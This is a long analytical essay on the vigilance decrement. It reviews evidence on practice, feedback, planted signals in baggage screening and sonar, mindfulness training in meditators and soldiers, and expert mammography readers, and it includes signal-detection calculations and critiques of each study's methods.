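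Smith and colleagues' other measurements give little support to the idea that practice makes each judgement take less mental effort. Average blood flow speed and rated workload were about the same in both sessions. People were less distressed and worried after the second session, but also less engaged. Smith and colleagues say the results don't support the mind-wandering theory, presumably because under that theory less engaged people should have drifted off task more and done worse. They are still concerned about the loss of engagement, since real operators may do the same watch hundreds of times.

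Much longer practice does seem to slow the decline. In 1991 Raja Parasuraman and Leonard Giambra reported on 36 young, middle-aged and old adults who did a 30-minute vigilance task over 20 sessions, with events appearing 15 or 40 times a minute. Hits rose and false alarms fell until both had almost levelled off. The decline within a session became smaller but never disappeared. The young adults eventually did as well at the fast rate as at the slow one. Practice did little to narrow the gap between young and old.

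A hyperbolic curve described the improvement best. On such a curve, if an observer needs k sessions to close half the gap between their first performance and their final level, the gap left after N sessions is

$$\text{gap}_N = \frac{\text{gap}_0}{1 + N/k}$$

If k is 3, the observer closes half the gap in three sessions, two-thirds in six and three-quarters in nine. On an exponential curve that halves the gap every three sessions, the observer would close seven-eighths of it in nine. So improvement is fast at first and then slows, and a study with two sessions covers only the beginning.

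The decline may look smaller after practice partly because people who detect nearly every signal have little room to get worse. The evidence that practice improves overall performance is stronger. *The vigilance decrement* recounts a 1961 symposium at which a participant described the same combination of more hits and fewer false alarms after practice, and suggested that observers had become stricter about reporting signals. Broadbent replied that a stricter criterion would lower both hits and false alarms, so the observers must have become better at telling signals from non-signals.

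### What consistent practice protects

Parasuraman and Giambra's volunteers got better at the task, but the decline did not disappear. In *Control and Automatic Processing During Tasks Requiring Sustained Attention* (1981), Arthur Fisk and Walter Schneider compared consistent and inconsistent letter search in 50-minute watches. They found the normal decline only when people had to search with effort, and advised designers to keep the relationship between signals and non-signals consistent. National Academies Press calls this the most impressive evidence for the benefits of training and says that the decline can be eliminated when a task becomes automatic.

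That claim is too strong, because hits still fell during the automatic search. Another of Schneider's experiments supports the idea that people had become more reluctant to respond. People searched one diagonal of a display for digits, a task they had practised until it was automatic, while making an effortful search for letters on the other diagonal. They did both without losing sensitivity on either, but became much more reluctant to report the digits.

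Automatic detection may also hold up well under other conditions. In Schneider's pilot studies, alcohol caused little loss in automatic search but reduced performance by 32 percent in a condition with inconsistent responses. He recommends that training include as many correct responses as possible. Guiding two aircraft together for refuelling takes about 20 minutes, so a trainee controller could practise it 24 times in an eight-hour day. A simulation that shortened each attempt to ten seconds would allow 2,880 attempts.

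### Practice with too many signals

Compressed practice teaches trainees to expect a signal every few seconds, but signals are much rarer on real watches. According to Gawron, newly trained operators show a much larger decrement than experienced ones, even though they seem more motivated and alert. Falling arousal can't explain this, but Craig's account can, if new operators start out overestimating the signal rate by more than experienced ones do.

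In the 1960s, Peter Colquhoun and Alan Baddeley varied how often signals appeared during practice. On a later watch with rare signals, performance declined more steeply among people who had practised with frequent signals than among those who had practised with rare ones. Gawron also reports that new operators' performance declines less if signals are rare during training.

Signal detection theory shows how much this advice worsens performance. Suppose an observer has a constant d' of 2.5, one item in 100 is a signal, and every kind of outcome matters equally. The observer always sets the ideal cutoff for the prevalence they expect.

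| Prevalence the observer expects | Signals detected | False alarms per 1,000 non-signals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in practice) | 76% | 36 |
| 5% (partly adjusted) | 53% | 8 |
| 1% (correct) | 28% | 1 |

An observer who has practised with frequent signals and slowly adjusts to the real rate will go from detecting 76 percent of signals to detecting 28 percent, with no loss of sensitivity. An observer whose training matched the real rate will detect 28 percent from the first minute, so realistic practice prevents the decline by lowering the starting point. This also explains how people who practise with frequent signals can do better later, as National Academies Press reports, and yet decline more.

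Whether an employer should want realistic expectations therefore depends on how serious a miss would be. For a factory inspecting cheap parts, 36 false alarms per thousand may be a nuisance that accurate expectations would remove. Where a miss could kill people, the trainee's inflated expectations are useful, but they wear off.

(Gawron gives a different account of the first step, in which a high signal rate in training makes people stricter, so that they ignore weak signals. Signal detection theory implies the opposite, as do Baddeley and Colquhoun's results with the rows of disks.)

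### Whether feedback teaches or motivates

Feedback could correct such expectations, or it could just make people try harder. Mackworth found that telling observers how they were doing could reduce or eliminate the decrement, whereas urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. This suggests that feedback helps by giving observers useful information, although being told of a miss may motivate them more than a general appeal does.

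The content of feedback also matters. Earl Wiener (1962) used a version of Mackworth's clock to compare no feedback, feedback on observers' own responses, and full feedback that also reported missed signals. Observers who received feedback only on their own responses made more false alarms after training, while those who were also told about their misses made fewer. Wiener thought the first group had acquired a habit of responding too much because they had to respond to get any feedback.

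Annett and Clarkson (1964), in *The Use of Cuing in Training Tasks*, asked whether people need feedback on their responses during training. Five groups of 20 people listened for a faint pip, lasting a twentieth of a second, in white noise. Each group took a five-minute test, trained for three five-minute sessions, rested for ten minutes, and then took two more five-minute tests without help. Every session contained 30 pips.

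| Training | Pips detected, before and after | Share of responses that were false, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| A light just before every pip | 32%, 46% | 30%, 26% |
| A light two seconds after every pip | 30%, 45% | 33%, 36% |
| Right or wrong after each response | 36%, 47% | 16%, 28% |
| A light before a pip only if they missed the last one | 29%, 34% | 32%, 35% |
| The last two combined | 36%, 48% | 26%, 27% |

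Training people with a light before every pip worked at least as well as telling them whether their responses were right or wrong, which is hard to explain if feedback works mainly by motivating people. The groups that had the light before every pip improved significantly on a measure combining hits and false alarms, as did the group trained with the combined method. The group told only whether its responses were right or wrong did not improve significantly. Annett and Clarkson concluded that trainees need information about the signal more than information about their responses.

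The case against ordinary feedback is weaker than it looks. False responses rose sharply in the group that received it, but they started at about half the level of most other groups and finished close to the cued group's. Chance differences between small groups tend to shrink in this way. The experiment also had no untrained participants, so some of every group's improvement may have come from hearing more pips.

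Annett and Clarkson also report that the ordinary-feedback group fell from 15.9 pips detected to 7.1 between the two final tests, while the cued group, which had a light before every pip, fell from 14.3 to 13.2. The figure of 7.1 can't be right, because the feedback group detected 46.9 percent of pips over the two tests, or about 14 per test, so its second score must have been close to 12. Fourteen of the 19 people in the feedback group did worse on the second test, compared with 10 of 20 in the cued group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that feedback leads to a steeper decline, and ten minutes of testing would be a poor guide to an hour's watch anyway.

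In a follow-up study for the US Navy, participants who saw the warning light during training but never heard a pip after it performed about as well later as those who had heard one. They could hardly have learned what a pip sounds like, but they seem to have learned how often pips come and how they are spaced. This fits the idea that much of the benefit lies in expectations. On another task in the same study, people had to judge differences in loudness. Feedback, from which they could learn where to draw the line between louder and not louder, improved performance over five one-hour sessions. Warning lights, which only showed them when to listen, did not.

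Feedback surely motivates as well. Schneider's laboratory rated its trainees as "ace", "good", "average" or "novice", and set the boundaries so that almost everyone was close to the next rating. He thought this kept people going better than a percentage did. Correctly detected targets appeared to spin off the screen, and he considered a $15 sound chip probably the most cost-effective component in the laboratory. These are impressions rather than controlled comparisons. Motivation matters because practice that takes hundreds of trials is boring, and some of his participants went ten hours without improving.

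Any extra effort that feedback prompts should fade once the feedback stops, while knowledge of the signal should remain. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cite several studies in which feedback improved performance during training and in a later session without it. These results favour learning as the explanation, though a test soon after training can't rule out lingering extra effort.

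### What carries over to another task

In 1967 Wiener trained people to watch a meter, some with feedback and some without, then gave them a different monitoring task. The new signal was a brief interruption of a steady light in one experiment, and of a tone played against white noise in the other. Because the group without feedback had also practised, any advantage would come from the feedback rather than from familiarity with monitoring.

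People trained with feedback detected significantly more of the interruptions in the light. Their advantage on the listening task was not significant, though the combined result of the two experiments was. The combined result doesn't establish that the training transferred from sight to hearing, because a strong effect in one experiment can make it significant even when the effect in the other is weak. The groups made similar numbers of false reports in both experiments, so the trained people weren't just saying yes more often.

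Wiener took the results to mean that vigilance training is mostly general, so practice on one watch should help on another whatever its exact demands. Szalma (1997) counters this with a 1994 study in which Becker, Warm and Dember used both simultaneous tasks and successive tasks, which rely on memory. Feedback training on simultaneous tasks evidently did not carry over as Wiener's claim requires. If training mainly taught people to keep their minds on the display, the type of judgement should hardly matter. The difference suggests that people learn something about the judgement itself, as predicted by the account in which training makes perception less demanding. Al-Shargie and colleagues likewise say the benefit of feedback carries over to tasks similar to the trained one.

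Companies that sell general attention training promise much wider benefits. Daniel Simons and colleagues reviewed the evidence for these products in 2016 and found that people reliably improve on the tasks they practise, less reliably on closely related tasks, and hardly at all on distant ones or in everyday life. Schneider's results are consistent with this, since his trainees lost their advantage when he rotated a familiar pattern.

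Neurofeedback gives people live information about their own brain activity. Megan deBettencourt and colleagues (2015) used it to train attention in a few dozen people, scanning them while they responded to pictures in which a face and a scene overlapped. When a trainee's brain activity showed attention slipping, the face or scene they were supposed to attend to became fainter, which made the task harder and prompted them to refocus. A control group saw changes driven by someone else's brain activity. Only people who received their own feedback made fewer errors afterwards. The control was strong because both groups used the same equipment and saw the same kind of changing pictures. But the training and the test used much the same task, so the study doesn't show that the benefit would transfer to monitoring a radar screen.

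Much of the evidence on action video games compares people who already play with people who don't. A review by Al-Shargie and colleagues reports that players detect more targets, respond faster and rate vigilance tasks as less demanding, but people with good attention may enjoy such games more. Training studies avoid this problem, and the review mentions one with 179 participants in which computer game training improved sustained attention, among other skills. This gain is convincing only if the comparison group did something equally engaging and had as much reason to expect a benefit. The review's coverage of games is also probably incomplete, because its listed search terms included chewing gum and fragrance but not video games. Al-Shargie and colleagues doubt that games are a practical remedy, since playing could distract operators from the job.

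### Planting signals on the job

If gains stay close to the trained task, it makes sense to practise on the job itself. But nobody in a working sonar room or at an airport checkpoint knows which signals the operator has missed, so nobody can give full feedback. Planting signals solves this problem because the right answers are known in advance.

Mackie, Wylie and Smith worked on signal injection for sonar, in which equipment adds an artificial target to the operator's normal display, then tells the operator whether they found it. Baggage screening uses a similar method called threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After deciding about the bag, the screener sees a message that the threat was not real. Screeners can also get feedback on real bags, since a hand search usually shows whether a suspicion was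 justified. Together, these two kinds of feedback come close to the full feedback that cut false alarms in Wiener's 1962 experiment.

Planted signals also raise the prevalence that operators expect. If a screener sees 1,000 items containing ten real signals and expects the true rate of 1 percent, the earlier table implies that they find about three of the ten and raise one false alarm. Planting 42 more signals brings the prevalence to 5 percent, and the screener then finds about five of the real ones and raises seven or eight false alarms. Planting therefore adds two or three detections, along with six or seven false alarms and 42 interruptions. That tradeoff is worthwhile when screening for bombs but probably not when checking for misprinted labels.

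The calculation holds only if planted signals look like real ones. If screeners can recognise the planted images by a slightly wrong edge or an odd brightness, they will learn to detect those flaws, and their expectations about real threats may not change. A fixed library of images causes a similar problem, since people who have seen the same pistol fifty times become very good at spotting that particular one. Schneider's trainees who practised on some members of a category kept most of their gain when tested on the others, so a large and changing library should help.

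Gawron's more basic objection is that introducing false signals is "akin to crying wolf" and can give operators an inaccurate picture of the state of the system. She cites a radar simulation by Richard Thackray and colleagues in which irrelevant signals greatly slowed people's responses to real ones. False signals matter less at a checkpoint, where the message appears before anyone evacuates the building, than on a ship, where a false contact might reach the captain. A sonar system would have to intercept the operator's report before others acted on it. Operators may also hesitate over a real contact while they wonder whether it is a test.

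Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tried concentrating planted signals in short sessions instead of spreading them through the whole shift. In 2005, they had shown that people looking for tools among other objects missed 7 percent of them when half the displays contained one, and 30 percent when only one display in a hundred did. Experiments published in 2007 traced the misses to a stricter criterion, not a loss of sensitivity. Several attempts to persuade people to adopt a better criterion failed. Brief bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback succeeded, and people kept the better criterion when they went back to searching for rare targets without feedback.

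In 2013 Wolfe's group reported a test of the method with 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who examined simulated bags in five blocks. In the first three blocks, at most 5 percent of the bags contained a threat and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half the bags contained a threat and the screeners got full feedback. When threats became rare again in the fifth, the screeners found more of them than in the first three and had a looser criterion, meaning they were more willing to report a threat.

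All the screeners did the blocks in the same order, so some of this improvement could have come from practice, although the burst should also loosen the criterion, as happened here. The fifth block came straight after the burst, and the earlier table suggests that the benefit would wear off as screeners relearned how rare threats are. They would then need further bursts, but neither experiment establishes how often. Like a telephone call to one of Mackworth's observers, a burst probably restores performance without changing how it declines afterward.

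## Whether mindfulness training slows the decline

Practice with feedback mostly helps people on the display they practised with, or on a similar one. In mindfulness training, people instead practise attending to something like the breath. If staying alert is a general skill, this should train it more directly than practice on a display would, and performance should also improve on unrelated tasks.

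Amishi Jha, a University of Miami psychologist who has studied mindfulness in soldiers for about 15 years, and two Army colleagues describe two kinds of exercise in *Mindfulness Training in Military Settings* (Jha, Izaguirre and Adler, 2025). In focused attention, the trainee concentrates on one object and returns to it after each distraction. In open monitoring, the trainee watches thoughts and sensations come and go without following any of them. They argue that both exercises use the same abilities: keeping to a goal, checking for lapses, suppressing distractions and switching back. They expect these abilities to carry over to other tasks because the practice is varied and difficult, and because the trainee must refocus without outside prompts.

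The argument is plausible, but someone watching the breath monitors only their own mind. A sonar operator must also judge faint echoes, which meditation does not obviously teach. Surprisingly, the best-known experiment suggests that this kind of judgment is what improves.

### Three months of meditation

MacLean, Ferrer and colleagues (2010), in *Intensive meditation training improves perceptual discrimination and sustained attention*, randomly assigned 60 experienced meditators, aged 22 to 69, to a three-month retreat or a waiting list. The retreat group spent about five hours a day at a centre in Colorado holding their attention on a chosen object, usually the breath. People on the waiting list carried on with their ordinary lives and travelled to the centre for tests at the start, middle and end of the retreat. About three months later, they did a retreat of their own.

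In the test, a vertical line appeared at the centre of a screen about every two seconds for 32 minutes, staying visible for 150 milliseconds each time. Ninety percent of the lines were long. The rest were slightly shorter, and people pressed a key when they saw one. Before each test, a ten-minute procedure adjusted the short line until the person could detect it about 75 percent of the time. People who could see finer differences got a short line closer in length to the long one, so everyone began the watch at about the same difficulty. The researchers used the length of the short line to measure discrimination. They scored detection with A′, an index of sensitivity that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect.

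After the first retreat, the meditators could distinguish smaller differences in line length than people on the waiting list. But when the test lines were adjusted to match this ability, the meditators' detection scores were no higher and fell just as fast. For the waiting-list group's retreat, the researchers instead kept each person's short line at the length set when that retreat began. Detection was then higher, and declined less during the test, than when the same people were on the waiting list.

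MacLean and colleagues explain this with resource theory, arguing that finer perception reduces the mental resources each judgement requires. The pattern fits their explanation, because the decline shrank only when finer perception could make the task easier. It does not support the idea that meditators had become better at staying alert in general. If they had, their decline should have been gentler even when trained and untrained people started at equal difficulty, but tests in the first retreat showed no such difference.

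The evidence for a gentler decline is also weaker than one would expect from a randomised trial. Random assignment protects only the comparison between the first retreat and the waiting list, and the decline did not differ between those groups. The positive result comes from comparing people's scores with their own earlier ones. By then they had completed the training and had already taken the test three times, and the researchers had stopped adjusting the lines, so the training was not the only thing that had changed.

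The gain in discrimination is better supported. It is also more surprising, because the meditators practised on their breath and saw no more lines than the waiting-list group did. They might have tried harder during the ten-minute procedure because they had just spent three months trying to improve their attention. Living in a quiet retreat centre could also have helped. However, Brown and colleagues (1984) found that people on a three-month retreat improved in visual discrimination compared with the retreat's staff.

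### Seven years later

The same volunteers also did a second task with the same lines but the opposite rule, pressing for every long line and holding back for the short ones. Zanesco, King and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive Aging and Long-Term Maintenance of Attentional Improvements Following Meditation Training*, followed their scores on this task for about seven years.

Results during the retreats matched those on the first task. When the researchers adjusted the lines before every test, training had no detectable effect on the decline. When they kept the lines fixed, accuracy fell by an average of 0.008 per four-minute block, and this loss shrank by about 0.002 at each successive assessment. That would cut the total fall over a full test from roughly 0.06 to roughly 0.03. Zanesco and colleagues also report higher accuracy and a smaller decline in a separate one-month training study.

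The overall gain from the first retreat is hard to estimate because it depends on a rough correction. Average accuracy apparently rose from 0.80 to 0.88, but the 0.80 is an adjusted score. At the opening test, the researchers set the lines at a level people could pick out 85 percent of the time, and saw no reliable decline. They then switched to a harder level, 75 percent, and multiplied the opening scores by 0.75/0.85 to make them comparable. Without that adjustment, the opening average would be about 0.91, higher than any later average for the group. Some of the gain is probably real, since the retreat group improved more than the waiting list did.

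This matters for the follow-up, because Zanesco and colleagues counted a gain as lasting if people had kept at least half of it. By that standard, accuracy held up for at least four years after the first retreat and at least two after the second, and the data were inconclusive for the years beyond. The steadiness of people's response times did not last. In the second group, the variability of response times fell from 0.26 to 0.20 during the retreat and was 0.27 seven years later. (This index is the standard deviation divided by the mean.)

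The decline within each test changed less consistently across the two groups. In the first group, it did not shrink during the retreat but shrank slowly over the following years. In the second group, it shrank during the retreat and then stayed about the same.

We can't tell from these results what three months of meditation does by itself seven years later. Forty-four people took the final test, and all 40 who gave information about their practice had kept meditating, with a median of about 1,900 hours outside retreats. Most had also been on at least one more retreat. No untrained group was left for comparison, because the waiting-list group had done its own retreat. Those who meditated more showed less age-related loss, but people who are ageing well may find it easier to keep up a demanding habit.

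### Courses of a few weeks

Few employers could send operators away for three months, so short courses matter more in practice. In *No Sustained Attention Differences in a Longitudinal Randomized Trial*, MacCoon, MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested the most common one, Mindfulness-Based Stress Reduction. It combines eight weeks of classes and daily homework with one full day of practice. Their volunteers, who had never meditated, spent about 28 hours in class and 31 hours practising at home, compared with roughly 450 hours on the retreat.

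The comparison group took an equally long course on exercise, nutrition and music therapy, with the same amount of homework. Everyone took the first test before learning which course they would get, and the researchers who ran the tests did not know either. The trial was therefore better controlled than the retreat study. The test was the line task, shortened to 24 minutes, with the lines adjusted each time.

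Average sensitivity did not improve in either group. The statistical model showed a flatter decline for the mindfulness group after the course (p = 0.006), but MacCoon and colleagues rejected this result because the mindfulness group had done worse than the health group in the opening minutes of that test, which left it less room to decline. The group averages support their caution. The loss of A′ per block shrank by nearly the same amount in both groups, from 0.014 to 0.009 in the mindfulness group and from 0.021 to 0.017 in the health group. Four months later, neither group did better than before the course.

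The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. MacCoon and colleagues judged their sample large enough by assuming an effect of 1.73 standard deviations, which would be enormous. With 29 people in one group and 25 in the other, they could reliably detect only a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. Adjusting the lines would also have hidden any benefit that came through finer perception, as the benefit in the first retreat seems to have done.

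Other trials of short courses have had mixed results. Prakash, Fountain-Zaragoza and colleagues (2020), in *Mindfulness and Attention*, summarise one by Randye Semple (2010), who assigned 53 adults to mindfulness, muscle relaxation or a waiting list. The two active groups practised for 20 minutes twice a day for four weeks. The mindfulness group became better than the controls at telling targets from other items on a sustained-attention test, but not at a test of ignoring conflicting information. Anderson and colleagues (2007) compared 39 people who took an eight-week course with 33 on a waiting list and found no difference on a task of watching for a target letter. Semple's result is about the level of performance rather than its decline over time. Her analysis also included only 14 to 16 people per group, so chance could easily produce this much disagreement between the trials.

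A trial by Jensen and colleagues (2012) included a mindfulness course and a stress-reduction course without mindfulness. Afterwards, people on both courses had steadier response times than untrained people who had no incentive to do well. If the course without mindfulness works as well, the benefit may come from being less stressed, or from having a teacher and a group. Extra effort is a less likely explanation, since untrained people who did have an incentive became less steady.

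### The soldiers' decrement study

Jha's group works mostly with soldiers in periods of intensive training, when attention tends to get worse, so it usually tests whether mindfulness prevents a loss over several weeks, not whether it raises performance above normal. In *Minds "At Attention"* (2015), soldiers preparing for deployment took one of two eight-hour courses, one emphasising mindfulness exercises and the other lectures about stress and resilience. The exercises seemed to help SART performance more. Since both groups had an instructor and eight hours of teaching, this is better evidence for the exercises than a comparison with no course would be.

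Only one of the group's studies of soldiers directly concerns the vigilance decrement. In *The Effects of Short-Form Mindfulness Training on the Vigilance Decrement*, Tsukahara, Schwartzman and colleagues (2025) gave 161 US Army soldiers an eight-hour mindfulness course over four weeks, while 71 others got no training. Everyone did a 20-minute SART before and after.

The trained soldiers' overall performance worsened less than the untrained soldiers' did, in both A′ and the steadiness of their response times. Within each test, before and after the course, A′ fell and response times grew more erratic over time. Training did not change this decline relative to the untrained group. Among the trained soldiers, those who had practised more showed a smaller decline during the second test, and Tsukahara and colleagues conclude that more practice "further protects against the vigilance decrement".

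That conclusion goes beyond the comparison they ran. Soldiers chose how much to practise, and those who chose to practise a lot may have been more conscientious or less tired, either of which could make their performance steadier during the test. If eight hours of teaching plus homework slowed the decline, the trained group as a whole should have shown some sign of slowing. Tsukahara and colleagues also do not mention random assignment, so even the difference in overall performance may partly reflect which soldiers got the course.

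The course could still affect the decline even though the groups did not differ. With groups of 161 and 71, a study can reliably detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations if the measurements are perfect, but slopes are hard to measure. Schwartzman and colleagues, who used a ten-minute SART, warn that estimates of the change in A′ become less reliable when each block contains fewer trials. If half the variation in the soldiers' measured slopes were noise, the true difference would have to be nearly 0.6 to show up as 0.4.

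The study remains a conference poster from March 2025. Jha's *Curriculum Vitae* (August 2026) lists no full paper on it, either published or under review. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the untrained soldiers' extra loss was trivial or serious. Jha and her colleague Scott Rogers also hold the copyright to the course materials, as they disclose in *The Effects of Mindfulness Training on Working Memory Performance* (2021). This is a good reason to want another laboratory to repeat the results, though not to dismiss them.

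### Dose, control group and task

| Study | Training | Compared with | Task | Level | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLean and colleagues, first retreat | About 450 hours | Waiting list | Rare short lines, difficulty adjusted | Finer discrimination, same A′ | No difference |
| MacLean and colleagues, waiting-list group's retreat | About 450 hours | Same people while waiting | Rare short lines, difficulty fixed | Higher | Flatter |
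| MacCoon and colleagues | About 59 hours | Health course | Rare short lines, difficulty adjusted | No difference in A′ | Flatter, but from a worse start |
| Semple | About 20 hours | Relaxation, waiting list | Sustained-attention test | Higher | Not tested |
| Anderson and colleagues | About 16 hours, plus any home practice | Waiting list | Rare target letter | No difference | Not tested |
| Tsukahara and colleagues | 8 hours, plus home practice | No training | 20-minute SART | Fell less over four weeks | No difference between groups |

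(Semple's and Anderson's rows follow the outcomes in the review by Prakash and colleagues.)

The amount of training alone does not explain the differences between these results. Semple's trainees improved after about 20 hours, while MacCoon's did not after 59, and the first retreat did not change the rate of decline after 450. Performance declined more slowly where the task had become easier for the trained group or where that group had started badly. The strictest comparison, against an equally engaging course, showed no gain in sensitivity.

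The large reviews are more favourable, but mostly about overall performance rather than its decline over time. Prakash and colleagues found 57 studies published before February 2019, 34 of them randomised. Retreat studies and non-randomised studies often reported gains, while randomised trials, especially those with an active comparison group, had more mixed results. The review puts long monitoring tasks in the same category as visual search and simple discrimination, so a gain in that category need not mean a slower decline.

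*Mindfulness enhances cognitive functioning* (2023), a later meta-analysis, pooled 111 randomised trials in people new to meditation. Jha and her co-authors cite the small-to-moderate gains it found in the accuracy of sustained attention. They also cite a RAND report that judged the overall effects of mindfulness training small and the evidence on attention, from 23 studies, moderately strong. A small average gain backed by fairly trustworthy evidence is compatible with everything in the table, including the unchanged slopes.

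### Expectations and volunteers

People who have spent weeks learning to concentrate know what result the researchers hope for on a concentration test, and people in the untrained group know they missed the training. Appeals, onlookers and payments can all raise detection without teaching any skill, so believing that one's attention has improved could plausibly raise it too. The retreat study is especially vulnerable to this problem because its participants knew their group before the first test. Prakash and colleagues call for active comparison groups and explicit efforts to reduce such expectations.

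Matched comparison courses and random assignment are both feasible, even in an army. *Comparing Mindfulness and Positivity Trainings in High-Demand Cohorts* describes a study in which 40 soldiers took a 16-hour mindfulness course and 40 took a matched course in positive thinking. In 2026, Jha's group also published two trials from a military school that were cluster-randomised, meaning that whole groups were assigned at random instead of individuals.

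The volunteers in the retreat study were experienced meditators willing to meditate for five hours a day, which many employees would refuse to do or would do half-heartedly. Shorter training might avoid this problem, and researchers have begun testing single sessions of 10 to 90 minutes, according to *Examining the Impact of Brief Mindfulness Practice on Sustained Attention*. But an improvement straight after one session would be more like the effect of a rest break than a trained skill, and an operator would presumably have to repeat the session before every watch.

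### From A′ to a real watch

Most of these results rest on A′, which is not as independent of the criterion as it looks. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, and H is larger, then

$$A' = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{(H-F)(1+H-F)}{4H(1-F)}$$

The earlier observer who mainly became stricter had hits fall from 80 to 65 percent and false alarms from 5 to 2 percent. That observer's d′ barely moved, but A′ fell from 0.93 to 0.90, which is half the decline that Zanesco and colleagues estimated over 32 minutes. (Their slightly different index gives the same two figures.) So if meditation only kept people from becoming more reluctant to respond, A′ would decline more gently, and the result would look like better-preserved sensitivity. This could still help an operator searching for submarines, but a change of instructions or a burst of practice with frequent targets might achieve the same effect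 in much less time.

The tasks also differ greatly from a real watch. The short line appeared about three times a minute, while Mackworth's clock produced a signal only every two minutes or so, and the longest test lasted 32 minutes. On the SART, pausing before each press is enough to reduce errors, and meditation might encourage that habit. The same habit would not help sonar operators who press a key once an hour, because they have no rhythm of pressing to interrupt.

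Jha and her co-authors answer that mindfulness training has improved marksmanship in the military, and driving skills and safety behaviour among civilians. These tasks are closer to real work than looking at lines on a screen. But a marksman knows when to concentrate, unlike someone on watch, and a better driving score is evidence only of better overall performance unless the researchers also track how driving changes over hours.

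### Mindfulness against training in the job

None of these trials compares mindfulness with training in the job itself. The comparison groups got relaxation, health classes, lectures, positive thinking or nothing, and no title on Jha's publication list from 2018 to 2026 suggests such a comparison. This is the comparison employers most need, because mindfulness training takes time away from practice at the display.

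The soldiers' course lasted eight hours, which is a lot of practice by the standards of detection training. In that time, an operator shown ten signals a minute would have 4,800 chances to detect one, and Schneider generally saw substantial gains within 200 correct detections. A fair trial would give the meditation and job-training groups the same number of hours, then test everyone weeks later on a long watch at their own display and another at an unfamiliar one. If mindfulness improves control of attention, the meditators' performance should decline more slowly on both. If job training mainly makes particular signals easier to see, its advantage should be largest on the familiar display and shrink or vanish on the other. In that case, a company whose operators watch one kind of screen for years would have little reason to choose meditation, but an army that moves people between radar, sentry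 duty and driving might have more.

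## Whether experts decline on their own tasks

Most people in the training experiments were students, recruits or volunteers watching laboratory displays. Professionals have years of practice on their own displays, so if practice or knowledge slows the decline, the effect should show in their work. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, count 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline. Only four measured it in real work: two with radar operators, one with baggage screeners and one with radiologists. Their own study is a fifth, and its result is the main reason to doubt that experts decline as laboratory participants do.

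### A million mammograms

In the English breast screening programme, two experts independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Each expert must read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analysed a year of this work at 46 centres, covering 360 experts and about 1.07 million women.

The screening software recorded the time of every decision, so the researchers could count how many cases a reader had examined since the last break, defined as 20 minutes without a decision. They also knew most of what the readers had missed, as few field studies do, because the cancer registry reported women who developed symptoms within three years. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and another 2,046 were diagnosed later.

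| Cases since the last break | Women recalled | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

The share of cancers that readers detected did not change significantly over 200 cases, which took most of them more than two hours. (Doctors call this share sensitivity. It is a hit rate, not d'.) Over the same cases, readers worked faster and recalled fewer healthy women. In a programme that screens two million women a year, the gap between the highest and lowest recall rates in the table amounts to 28,400 women a year. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that performance improves with time on the task and recommend letting experts read up to 200 cases in a row if they wish.

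These data are observational, so the researchers checked whether something other than time could produce the pattern. The data came from a trial in which, for half the batches, the second reader worked through the cases in the opposite order to the first. Recalls and reading times fell for both readers, so differences between women at the front and back of a batch can't be the cause. The researchers also checked whether quick readers with low recall rates chose the longest sessions, so that only they were left by the 200th case. When they compared only sessions that reached a given length, they saw the same fall at every length. Including the cases that readers had moved out of order didn't change the result.

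The fall in recalls is therefore well established, but the evidence that detection held steady is weaker than "no significant change" suggests. In the model, every five extra cases multiplied the odds of finding a cancer by 0.998 (95 percent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 cases, that compounds to about 0.92 (interval 0.79 to 1.03). So the best estimate is that readers found about 8 percent fewer cancers by the 200th case, but the data are compatible with anything from a fifth fewer to slightly more.

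The original trial has a similar problem. In *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2014) reasoned that if readers' performance declines over a batch, reversing the order for one of them would mean they were at their best for different women, and so would catch more cancers. Reversing the order made no difference. But a typical batch had only 35 women, over which the model implies a loss of about 1 percent per reader. The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise from 7.8 to 8.3 cancers per thousand women, or about 6 percent, so it could not have detected the benefit of correcting so small a loss.

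The readers could also look at a difficult image for longer, pause for a few minutes without ending the session, and stop when they felt tired. Results from the 200th case therefore come from sessions that readers chose to continue that long. These results are good evidence about experts who can stop, but much weaker evidence about people who have to stay at the screen until a shift ends.

### A change of criterion

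Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think the readers became stricter without becoming better or worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue. Their estimates fit this, since d' stayed about level while the criterion rose.

A stricter criterion would only slightly reduce the number of cancers found. In readers' first session of the day, they wrongly recalled about 4.7 percent of healthy women in the first 30 cases and 3.5 percent after the 90th. Suppose they began by detecting 81 percent of cancers, the programme's overall figure. Under the standard model with a constant d', a criterion strict enough to cut false recalls that much would lower detection to about 77 percent. For every thousand women, of whom about ten have cancer, this means 12 fewer false recalls and 0.4 fewer cancers found, a loss well within the study's margin of error.

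The researchers suggest, more optimistically, that English readers recall women so readily that being a little stricter only excludes women with minimal signs of cancer. This would be true if extra recalls add very little detection when recall is already that high, and the standard model may well overstate the loss. But their data aren't enough to tell a small loss from none.

To explain why readers also speed up, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues borrow the multiple-decision model, which Jeremy Wolfe and M. J. Van Wert proposed in 2010 for searches in which targets are rare. In this model, the searcher picks a region of the image and reports a target if the evidence there meets a decision criterion. Otherwise the searcher moves to another region, stopping when the effort spent reaches a quitting threshold, the point at which further looking no longer seems worthwhile. When targets are rare,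 people raise the criterion and lower the quitting threshold, so they dismiss some targets they have looked at and stop before reaching others. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues propose that time on the task has the same two effects.

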